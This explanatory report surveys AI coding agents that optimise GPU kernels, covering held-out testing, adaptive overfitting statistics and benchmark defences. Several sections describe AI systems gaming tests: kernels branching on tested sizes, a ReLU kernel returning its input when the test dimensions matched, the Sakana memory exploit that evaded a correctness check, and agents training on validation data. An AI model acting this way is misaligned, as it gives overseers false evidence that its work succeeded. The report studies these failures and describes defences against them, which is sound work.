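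Gemini used the same trick but kept a general version for other dimensions. Its kernel was 10.7 times as fast in the tests and 17.6 times as fast in 24 dimensions. GPT-5.5 wrote fixed versions for 8, 16, 24 and 32 dimensions and also kept a general one. Its kernel was 7.19 times as fast in the tests and 18.6 times as fast in 24 dimensions. Gemini's result suggests that Opus gained nothing by leaving out the general version.

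A similar failure occurred on a Metal-ZK task. Gemini wrote code for two kinds of arithmetic, but the tests used only one. In the code for the other, a constant was wrong by 5 in about nine billion. Gemini's kernel ran 36.5 times as fast as the original in the tests but gave wrong answers on the held-out case. GPT-5.5 wrote the constant correctly, and its kernel ran 46.0 times as fast as the original in the tests and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out case.

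A developer could have caught Gemini's mistake by requiring a correctness test for every branch. This would not have caught the fault in Opus's sampler, because the tests in 32 dimensions ran the same branch that a test in 24 dimensions would have run.

### A multiplication routine without a suspicious branch

One kernel mentioned earlier became slower on the held-out case although it had no new branch. It performed *carry-less multiplication*, a form of binary multiplication used in cryptography. This works like long multiplication, except that 1 + 1 gives 0 with nothing carried to the next column. In binary, 11 times 11 is normally 1001, but the carry-less result is 101.

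Opus rewrote the routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. Apple's GPUs have no built-in instruction for this multiplication, so the kernel has to build it from simpler operations. The new routine first stores the products of one number with each of the 16 possible four-bit values. It then goes through the other number four bits at a time and looks up the product for each group.

Multiplying two 128-bit numbers takes three copies of this routine per thread, and their tables caused no problems in the tests. The held-out case uses 256-bit numbers and needs five 128-bit products, so each thread contains 15 copies, and the chip has to move some of their data to slower memory. As a result, the speed-up fell from 2.10 in the tests to 0.34 on the held-out case, although the answers were still correct.

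The 256-bit case never appeared in Opus's written reasoning over ten rounds. The other models found methods that worked in both cases. Gemini's kernel was 3.44 times as fast on the tested numbers and 4.13 times as fast on the larger ones, and GPT-5.5's was 4.25 and 4.49 times as fast.

Gallego counts Opus's kernel as fingerprinting because its speed depends on the configuration. The second grader called it overfitting, which fits this report's definitions better because the new routine does not recognise anything.

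### Removing the held-out case from the task description

Three Metal-ZK task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. One task involves arithmetic with remainders for Kyber, an encryption scheme, and Dilithium, a signature scheme. All the tests used Kyber's divisor, 3329, but the description also listed Dilithium's, 8380417. GPT-5.5 wrote a specialised routine for each divisor, and its kernel ran 3.92 times as fast in the tests and 4.08 times as fast on the held-out case.

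This kernel would be fine for someone who needs only those two divisors. But its held-out result shows that the model used information from the task description, not that the kernel works well with other divisors.

To measure the effect of such disclosures, Gallego reran all three models on each of the three tasks, once with the original description and once with every mention of the held-out case removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners contained special code for the held-out case. With the mentions removed, none of those four model and task combinations produced such code, but one other did. In a task based on hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for 32-byte outputs, a standard size that it could have known from public documents. It also tuned the other sizes, and its gain transferred.

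The disclosures clearly influenced what the models wrote, but their effect on the results is less clear. Seven of nine winners passed the held-out test with the original descriptions, and eight of nine passed without the disclosures. In two of the tasks, all 12 winners passed easily, with speed-ups of at least 10. The table gives the held-out speed-ups for the remaining task, the one with the two divisors, including those from the main study, which also used the original description.

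| Model | Main study, disclosed | New run, disclosed | New run, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.21 | wrong answers | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.96 | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.08 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

The paper emphasises GPT-5.5's fall from 2.31 to 0.68 as evidence that removing the disclosure exposed a failure to generalise. That is a reasonable interpretation of this one pair of results, but the other two models did better without the information. Gemini's result also changed from 3.96 to 0.54 between two runs with the same description. One run per condition is too few to show that removing the disclosure caused GPT-5.5's fall.

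The variation also affects the main count of failures, because each of the 53 gains comes from a single run. Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs. One gain transferred again almost unchanged. Another task had a held-out speed of 0.89 times the original both times, although the second kernel had a different weakness. The multiplication task produced no gain the second time. So a repeat of the whole study would probably find many of the same kinds of failure, but not necessarily in the same tasks or at the same rate.

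### Six rules for held-out tests

Gallego draws six rules from the two suites:

1. Check that the task description does not reveal the held-out configuration.
2. Choose a held-out configuration that a model cannot guess from a short public list. For sizes, avoid obvious choices such as powers of two.
3. Don't rely on instructions to keep the code general.
4. Search the code for branches on configuration values, but also run it on unexpected cases, since some failures have no such branch.
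5. Compare the program's held-out speed with that of the starting program, as well as checking its answers.
6. Report the cause of each failure along with the overall rate.

The evidence for the fifth rule is particularly clear. All nine kernels tuned to a tested configuration gave correct answers on the held-out case, so they would have passed a held-out test that checked only correctness, but eight were slower than the original.

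Evidence from outside the two suites also supports the second rule. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical language-model mistakes in nine kernels, and all nine passed a test at one fixed size. One mistake, in a function that turns scores into probabilities, appeared only when the data did not fill the last block. That kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes but failed six of ten at awkward ones. Because Sarkar planted the mistakes, the experiment shows what the tests can miss but not how often models make such mistakes.

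The held-out size does not always have to be awkward to expose a problem. For the Fourier transform it was 256, a power of two, which still exposed the slow fallback because it was larger than any tested size. An unusual size also does not help against every kind of overfitting. Gallego proves a limit on how much a program can gain from branches on specific values when there are very many possible values, but the limit does not cover methods fitted to the data's statistics.

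The evidence does not fully support the third rule. The task descriptions required general code, and one of them prohibited fixing configuration values in advance. Opus complied by writing code that read the value at run time and branched on it. The prohibition was too weak to prevent the problem, but Gallego did not compare runs with and without it. A clearer instruction, such as a warning that the kernel's speed on other configurations would also count, might work better.

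### When tuning to a size is legitimate

Some researchers think that tests should not penalise code for relying on a known size. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that fixing the size is one of the main ways to make a kernel fast. They had seven language models write kernels for NVIDIA chips. In one example, a loop written for exactly 64 channels helped a kernel run 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The kernel's speed with 128 channels does not matter if it is for a neural network that always has 64 there.

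Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from code that relies on the values in the test data. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The test data contained no negative numbers. If the input had the same dimensions as the test data, the kernel returned it unchanged, which made it appear 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For inputs with other dimensions, it calculated ReLU correctly.

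A held-out test that changed only the size would miss this trick, because the program would run the correct code at the new size. The researchers caught it by keeping the size and making the numbers negative. Their tests never changed the size, so they would have missed the slow Fourier transform and the faulty sampler. A program that has to handle varied inputs needs tests that change the size and tests that change the numbers.

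The researchers also tried to prevent such tricks, not just detect them. Two language models inspected 453 kernels that had passed the stricter tests and still ran faster than PyTorch, and after a manual review the researchers identified four that cheated. They removed the test data and exact dimensions from the prompts for those four problems and had the models write the kernels again. All four tricks disappeared. The measure is simple and promising, although some of the tricks might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the original prompt. Hiding the dimensions also prevents a model from tuning a kernel to them.

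These results complicate Gallego's claim that selection pressure alone produces fingerprinting. The models in *KernelBench-Verified* wrote each kernel in a single reply, without feedback from earlier attempts, although the researchers kept the fastest correct kernel out of five. A model given the test conditions can evidently write code that exploits them before any feedback loop begins.

However, models do not always use the size they are shown. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models for kernels at ten stated sizes and found that they mostly reused the same few block settings. In matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. Measured feedback may push models to tune more closely for particular sizes. Comparing the first kernel in each of Gallego's runs with the final winner would help show how much the loop contributed.

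Whether a specialised kernel is good enough depends on how many sizes people use. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) built a benchmark from records of AI models running in a company's data centre. The benchmark contains 30 operations in 440 combinations of dimensions, or about 15 per operation. Testing three sizes per operation would leave most of these combinations unchecked. A company with such records could test every size it uses and keep a general kernel for any that appear later.

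## How repeated testing inflates a score

Every score from a limited number of tests depends partly on luck, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring program favours lucky programs as well as good ones. The winner's score is therefore usually too high, even if no program exploits a flaw in the tests. The error grows with the number of versions the loop compares and shrinks with the number of tests. It can grow much faster when earlier results influence later versions.

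### The best of 100 equal programs

Suppose that 100 programs each have a true pass rate of 50%, and that a loop scores all of them on the same 50 tests. Assume that every result is independent, like the toss of a coin. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a program's score and its true pass rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 points. The highest of 100 such scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the best program should score near 68%. On 50 new tests, its expected score is 50% again.

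| Equal programs compared | Expected best score, 50 tests | Expected best score, 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 51.1% |
| 100 | 68% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 52.3% |

Comparing more programs inflates the winner's score only slowly. Scoring each program on a hundred times as many tests cuts this inflation to a tenth, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of tests.

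Luck also affects single comparisons. The candidate described earlier solved eight tasks that the incumbent had failed and failed five that the incumbent had solved. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 13 tasks would be a coin toss, and the candidate would win at least eight of them 29% of the time.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. An update loop can't do this with its selection tests, because it needs them in every round.

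### When scores shape the next program

The 100 programs in the example existed before the test began. In an update loop, each result influences what the model writes next, which makes the testing *adaptive*. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how misleading this can be with an attack on the public leaderboard of a prediction contest. Participants submit lists of yes-or-no answers, and the leaderboard reports the share that is correct. The attacker knows nothing about the subject:

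1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list tends to agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 400 random lists and 4,000 questions, the best single list should score about 52%, but the vote should score about 57%. On any other questions, the vote would be right half the time. For k lists and n questions, the vote's inflation grows with √(k/n), while the inflation from picking the best list grows only with about √(log k / n).

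### A bound for one bit per round

An appendix to Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker* applies this theory to update loops. In the simplest version, the loop tells the model only whether it accepted the last candidate. That is one bit of information per round, so k rounds leak k bits about the tests. The argument needs four assumptions:

- The N test instances are independent random draws from the conditions the score is meant to represent.
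- Every score lies within a fixed range of width B.
- Each reply comes from a finite set, such as "accept" and "reject".
- The tests influence new candidates only through these replies.

Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

The proof works by listing everything the loop could have done:

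1. Before drawing the tests, write down every possible sequence of replies. Each sequence determines the next candidate. With k one-bit replies, there are at most 2^(k+1) candidates, including the starting program.
2. Every candidate on this list is independent of the tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, therefore limits the chance that its score is too high by more than r to e^(−2Nr²/B²).
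3. Add up these chances for the whole list. The formula for r makes the total at most β.
4. Whatever replies the loop actually receives, every candidate it tests is on the list, so the bound covers the real run.

Using k rounds of one-bit feedback can inflate a score no more than choosing the best of about 2^k programs written in advance. The bound is of order √(k/N) because the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k.

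For k = 25, √(k/N) is 0.5 with 100 tests and 0.05 with 10,000. The full formula, which includes the constants, gives 32 and 3.2 points on a 100-point scale at 95% confidence. These are upper bounds, and an ordinary run may fall far below them.

Gallego also shows that a loop can reach this rate if programs can recognise individual test instances. Suppose the instances fall into 12 equally common groups, and a program can tell which group an instance belongs to. One candidate does better than a neutral program on group 1 and worse by the same amount on group 2. Its true average is the same, but it wins the comparison if the test happens to contain more instances from group 1. Five more comparisons do the same for the other pairs of groups. The final program does well on whichever group in each pair has more instances in the test, and badly on the other.

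This program is no better than the neutral one in general. With 48 test instances and the largest shift the model allows, its measured score is on average at least 3 points too high on a 100-point scale. In simulations the excess was about 14 points, from only six bits of feedback. The construction always compares candidates with the same neutral program, while the incumbent in a real loop changes. But if the loop reports scores, the model can still work out these comparisons from them.

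The kernels that branched on the tested sizes did something similar, though nobody designed the attack. Three configurations are far too few for the bound to give a useful guarantee. Even with only one bit of feedback per round for ten rounds, the bound is 1.33 times the entire range of scores. A guarantee to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 randomly drawn configurations with that feedback, or about 67,000 with full numerical feedback. The larger figure counts every bit of every reported speed, though many of those bits are probably timing noise that a model can't use. The bound also assumes random draws, but the three configurations were a fixed list.

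### Limiting what a test reveals

The counting argument goes back to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which built on their earlier *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). If k bits can describe all earlier results, a later analysis can receive at most 2^k different inputs. Short answers therefore limit overfitting to the data, even when the analyst reacts to every one.

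The Thresholdout method lets an analyst reuse held-out data. The analyst develops a model on training data, then checks whether its score holds up on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, Thresholdout only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The noise hides the influence of individual held-out cases, so the analyst can't easily fit a model to them. The number of checks the analyst can safely make grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided the analyst does not overfit the training data too often.

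Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method, the Ladder, for contest leaderboards. It publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best, so participants learn nothing from small random differences. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the best score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. The worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely increases with the number of submissions k.

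In a simulation of the voting attack, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while those on the Ladder had only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking, so the Ladder's protection had little downside.

An update loop that requires a minimum gain already implements half of this method. The other half is to withhold the scores of rejected candidates, but most of the loops described so far report them.

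### Little inflation in contests and on ImageNet

Two studies from 2019 looked for this kind of overfitting and found surprisingly little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 Kaggle contests, in which participants see their scores on a public part of the test data and a private part decides the winner. The most popular contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test cases. If each submission counts as one bit and constants are ignored, √(k/N) is 0.38, more than a third of the scale. In the contests the study examined closely, even the top submissions' scores differed by only about one point between the two parts.

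Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger differences. One had not divided its data randomly, and the others had very small or effectively small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on the smaller CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is evidence against severe overfitting, which should have made later models' gains smaller on the new tests because those models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old ones. A loss that affected all models equally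 would not show up in this comparison, as the researchers acknowledge.

One explanation is that researchers often behave like the Ladder, paying attention only to clear improvements. Another, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. The example of 100 programs assumed independent results. If the programs all had the same results on 45 of the 50 tests and differed at random on the other five, luck would lift the best score by only about 5 points instead of 18.

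### Whether automatic loops are different

Repeated testing does not have to inflate a score much, even though automatic loops can run more rounds than a person would and a language model can read every line of feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude Opus develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred rounds. The agents saw a score on validation data after each attempt. Scores on separate held-out data followed the validation scores closely for all eight datasets.

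The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. Fifty such answers can leak much less than 50 bits, because most of them are no. If seven of the 50 models beat the best so far, and the first always counts as one of them, the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways, so identifying the actual sequence takes about 24 bits.

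Bertran and colleagues also tested whether the winning strategies depended on details of the validation data. They gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy, but no access to the validation data. The description was at most 32 tokens (pieces of words), too short to include much about the quirks of individual validation examples. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

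The result changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score "at all costs". In 38 of 102 saved versions, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Some agents had trained their models on the validation examples. The researchers deliberately made overfitting easy, in some tasks by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents overfit in normal use. But many coding agents can read their visible tests, so the reassuring contest results are a poor guide to how they will behave.

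A loop can also accept many useless changes without inflating its final score much. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports loops of 200 rounds on the task of predicting forest types. In each round, the language model Qwen2.5-7B proposed up to eight changes. The simplest rule accepted the change with the largest measured gain. Under the researchers' own rule, REUSE, the model receives only the identity of the accepted change, if any. REUSE applies the coin-toss test described above and requires stronger evidence as rounds and acceptances accumulate, to account for all the histories that could have occurred. The model can still get detailed feedback from separate development data.

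| Rule | Tests | True gain, points | Gain overstated by, points | Accepted changes that did not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 2,000 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 75 of about 390 |
| Largest gain | 10,000 | 7.19 | 0.15 | 71 of about 426 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 0 of about 96 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 0.06 | 0 of about 177 |

Each row covers 30 runs. Under the simple rule, nearly a fifth of accepted changes did nothing or made the program worse, yet the final programs were as good as those from REUSE. The false acceptances did little harm to accuracy here, though they would make a record of "improvements" unreliable. The researchers judged each change on 50,000 further examples, too few to classify very small gains and losses with certainty.

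A simpler correction that divides the permitted error evenly among all comparisons also accepted no useless changes, but with 2,000 tests it gained only 2.35 points. By the published formula, REUSE becomes stricter than this correction no later than about round 30, so REUSE's advantage must come from the early rounds or from how it uses the development data.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise suggests that the problem is common but not universal. In automatic searches for good model settings, about 60% of runs showed no overfitting of this kind.

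Many agent projects have far fewer tests than any of these studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes held-out sets of four to eight cases, so one case moves the score by 12 to 25 points. In its largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, an update raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5 points, or two cases. The paper presents this as good evidence that the gain generalised, but if two equally good versions differed on only two cases, the new one would win both a quarter of the time.

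A simple precaution is to use different tests for the search and for the final choice. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) chose each run's final program on separate validation problems and returned the starting program if nothing beat it. This improved average held-out speed for every search strategy tested. The chosen program's validation score is still slightly inflated, because the program was selected for that score. An unbiased estimate needs a further set of tests that the developers use only once. If they change the loop after seeing the result and test again on the same set, the new score starts to become biased too.

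### Why more tests do not cure distribution shift

All these methods estimate how a program performs on more tests of the same kind. Suppose the program that scored 68% on 50 tests has a true pass rate of 50% on such tests, but 40% on its users' tasks. Luck accounts for 18 points of the 28-point gap, and distribution shift for the other 10. With 5,000 tests, luck would account for only about 1.8 points, but the 10 points from distribution shift would remain.

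The packing rule FSW shows how large that remainder can be. Testing it on a million more Weibull instances would have confirmed its low excess there without revealing that it needed twice as many bins as best fit elsewhere. The new ImageNet images show that even a small shift can matter. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled photos, varying only how readily people had matched the photos to their labels. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions.

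Developers can separate the two errors by testing the final program twice. They first run it on new tests of the original kind, as Kaggle does with its private data, and the drop in score measures the inflation. They then run it on tests drawn from actual use to see how much further the score falls when conditions change.

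## The AI CUDA Engineer and longer optimisation runs

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system which it said could make common machine-learning operations run 10 to 100 times as fast. Within days, outside programmers found that some of its programs bypassed the correctness test. The system was an update loop like the one that wrote the Metal kernels, but it wrote programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and worked on many more tasks. Later studies have measured how often such loops raise the visible score without real benefit, and whether longer runs make this worse.

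### Speed-ups of up to 381 times

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests its system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies an operation written in PyTorch, and the system must write a faster kernel that gives the same output.

1. A language model translates the operation into CUDA. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong output, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again.
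2. Several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, propose faster versions. Their prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest.
3. The system tests and times the proposals on a GPU.
4. Successful kernels go into an archive, which supplies examples for other tasks.

The second and fourth steps could spread a trick that exploited the test as well as good ideas, as in other loops that reuse their best programs.

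The median speed-up was a modest 1.34x over all 250 tasks, and the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of them. But the results page by Lange and colleagues also highlighted speed-ups of 381x and 147x on two operations. False results tend to show up among the largest speed-ups, even when there are too few of them to change the median much.

### How outside users found the exploit

Sakana knew before publication that its system could cheat. It had thrown out some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025). The improved test still had a loophole.

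Sakana had released its kernels, so others could run them. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug in the original code, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. In a 22 February update, copied on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* page, Sakana credited a reader called main_horse with helping to expose the cheating. The company said the system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, along with other exploits in the tasks. It apologised and promised to revise the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, later put the likely gain at 10% to 100% (a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times), according to a Nikkei Asia report listed by Techmeme.

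Sakana's statement did not explain the memory exploit in detail, but a known weakness of this kind occurs when the test runs the PyTorch version first and then releases the memory that holds its output. The GPU may give the same memory to the new kernel. If the kernel writes nothing there, PyTorch's answers remain, and the test accepts them as the kernel's own. More test inputs would not expose this, because PyTorch would calculate the right answers for those too.

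*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) closes this loophole by keeping the PyTorch output in memory until the comparison is over, so that memory cannot be reallocated to the kernel. Its system also inspects the code before compiling it and rejects kernels that use PyTorch for the whole calculation. The prompt also discourages cheating, but the paper does not count this as enforcement.

### What the stricter benchmark removed

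In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They first ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 once they excluded tasks they considered contaminated. They listed 88 such tasks. If both averages cover every eligible task, the excluded ones averaged about 5.2.

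Cheating does not explain the whole drop. For 62 of the 88 tasks, the only objection was that the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had judged the PyTorch version inefficient or redundant. One of these tasks multiplies each row of a matrix by its own number. The PyTorch version puts those numbers on the diagonal of a square matrix of zeros, then performs a full matrix multiplication. With 4,096 rows, this takes 4,096 times as many multiplications as necessary. The new kernel skipped the zeros and ran 51 times as fast. Its answers were correct, but a programmer could have got much of the gain by rewriting the PyTorch code.

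Another kernel ran 124 times as fast because the task was broken. The task ends with a function that turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, but the list has only one entry, so the share is always 1 and the final output is the same constant for every input. The kernel returned that constant, so it would pass any correctness test, including a held-out one, without speeding up the calculation the task was meant to represent. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, unlike the matrix kernel, which was a real improvement on a poor starting point.

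To find tasks like this, the researchers checked whether changing the input noticeably changed the output. They also excluded tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because a kernel can pass these by returning zeros if the test tolerates errors of 0.01.

The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights, and measures its speed in more than one way. It also covers the *backward pass*, the part of training that calculates how to adjust a network's weights. In these tests, the best forward kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and gains on the backward pass were smaller.

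Three language-model verifiers screen the code before it runs on a GPU. On balanced sets of 30 kernels, where chance is 50%, they were 73% to 82% accurate. That is too low for a final decision, but high enough to save GPU time. With the verifiers, 80% to 85% of forward kernels were valid, compared with 55% to 70% without them.

The stricter tests did not eliminate overfitting. The loop checked correctness under several settings but optimised speed for only one. On sizes the search had not used, kernels for two simple operations lost performance, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

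*KernelBench-Verified* found a similar drop when it used a fairer baseline and hidden test data. According to a summary by the AI company Turing, the best model's average speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

### Visible gains without real gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measured the problem across thousands of runs. It is earlier work by the four researchers who built SpecBench. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on two kinds of task:

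- In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the loop saw the speed of a kernel running alone. The real test put the kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained.
- In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, which involve problems such as scheduling and packing, the loop saw scores on a limited set of cases. The real test used the full hidden set.

Each run lasted 100 steps. There were three runs per task for each combination of three models and five set-ups, which gave 1,935 runs on KernelBench and 450 on ALE-Bench. The set-ups differed only in whether and when the agent had to criticise its own work.

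Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the real score did not. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. In the plain loop without self-criticism, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%. On KernelBench, Claude had the highest rate in the plain loop, at 84.0%, and GPT-5.1-Codex the lowest, at 70.5%.

These rates cover much more than cheating. On ALE-Bench, the paper uses "reward hacking" to mean overfitting to the visible cases. On KernelBench, its examples include switching off the calculations needed for training and writing code for a narrow set of sizes. But a kernel could also count as reward hacking after a genuine improvement. If the original kernel takes up 2% of training time and the new one is twice as fast, training becomes only about 1% faster, and a small timing error could make it appear slower. The researchers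 required no minimum change in either score.

This may partly explain why the rate is much higher than the 30% in Gallego's experiments, which counted only gains of at least 5% and did not involve full training runs. The 73.8% is useful to someone who wants to train networks faster, because it shows how often a faster kernel brought no measurable benefit, but it is not an estimate of how often models cheat.

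### Whether longer runs make it worse

In the study's best-known result, the KernelBench figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls this figure the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes it as the difference between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one. The two measures can differ because a kernel might speed up training without being faster on its own. The paper does not explain why the figure at step 100 is well below the overall rate of 73.8%, although every run had 100 steps.

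Zhao and colleagues think the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly exploit the visible score. That may be right, but the increase could also arise because a run can't count as reward hacking until it has a visible gain, and longer runs have more time to find one. In the invented example below, every real gain also appears in the visible score.

| Steps | Tasks with a visible gain | Tasks with a real gain | Difference | Visible gains that are not real |
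|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 26 points | 65% |
| 100 | 90 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 58 points | 64% |

The difference rises almost exactly as it does in the study, yet a visible gain is as likely to be real after 100 steps as after 10. The longer runs also more than double the number of real gains. To distinguish the two explanations, the study would need to report the share of visible gains that fail at each step.

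In SpecBench, the gap between visible and held-out scores stayed above zero throughout the search, and among the worst tenth of runs it often grew. A program that passes few visible tests can't have a large gap, so part of this growth may again come from rising visible scores. Still, given this result, running the loop for longer is unlikely to repair the faults by itself.

More rounds do not always lead to more reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites an agent's scaffold, then tests successive versions of the agent on kernel tasks not used for selection. The test was modelled on the ICLR study and covered 38 combinations of kernel and training task. Later agents reward-hacked less often than earlier ones, although the grade used for selection did not measure reward hacking. The paper does not identify which changes were responsible.

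### Asking the agent to criticise its own work

The ICLR study also tested a remedy called *retrospection*, in which the model reviews the code changes and scores so far and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If it suspects a problem, later prompts include a warning. One version triggers a review whenever the visible score reaches a new best. The others trigger one at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of steps. The table shows the percentage of runs counted as reward hacking.

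| When the agent reviews its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

On KernelBench, two versions cut the rate by 17 and 19 points, and the other two did not help. It is hard to see why about 15 reviews per run should help when 10 or 20 do not, so the result at 15% needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since an exploit is most likely to enter the incumbent at that point. But this method had the worst result on ALE-Bench, although a few unusual tasks could have a large effect there because there are only ten.

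Retrospection leaves the acceptance rule unchanged, so the loop can keep a program that the model has just criticised if it has the highest visible score. A stronger version would prevent suspected exploits from becoming parents, like the second agent described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. Even that might do little for ALE-Bench, because a program overfitted to a few scheduling problems may contain nothing that looks suspicious.

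### Checks on submitted code

GSO is a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software projects. A solution counts if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speed-up. Its developers added a judge based on GPT-5, which reads the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a list of criteria. The judge reviews each case several times independently, and the final verdict is the majority verdict.

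It classed an average of 30% of attempts as reward hacks. The correctness tests caught many of them, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. Between 1% and 5% remained under the full speed requirement. Adjusting the scores for hacks still moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth.

GSO's judge looks for overfitted and damaged code as well as tampering. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up a library that fetches rows of data. Fetching is much faster when the row numbers are consecutive, so the model tested for this using only the first, middle and last numbers. The rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 pass this test, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. In another case, a Gemini model made a library faster by deleting code that users need to save certain objects. The tests did not cover saving, so this was a silent regression.

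The expert's version probably helps the judge notice such omissions, but an update loop looking for a new solution has no expert version to compare against. The developers also refined the judge by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it flagged, which is a good way to find false alarms but reveals little about the hacks it misses.

KernelGuard protects public contests in which people and coding agents submit GPU kernels. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes its three layers. The first is a set of fixed rules written by experts. The second rejects results that are faster than the hardware could produce. The third is a language-model judge that can use tools. The developers turn the judge's most confident findings into new fixed rules, which take less compute to run and are easier to audit.

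The hardware check needs only simple arithmetic. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. A chip that performs up to 1,000 trillion operations a second needs at least 0.137 milliseconds, so a kernel timed at 0.05 milliseconds has not done the work. This check catches impossible timings but not an overfitted kernel that runs at a believable speed.

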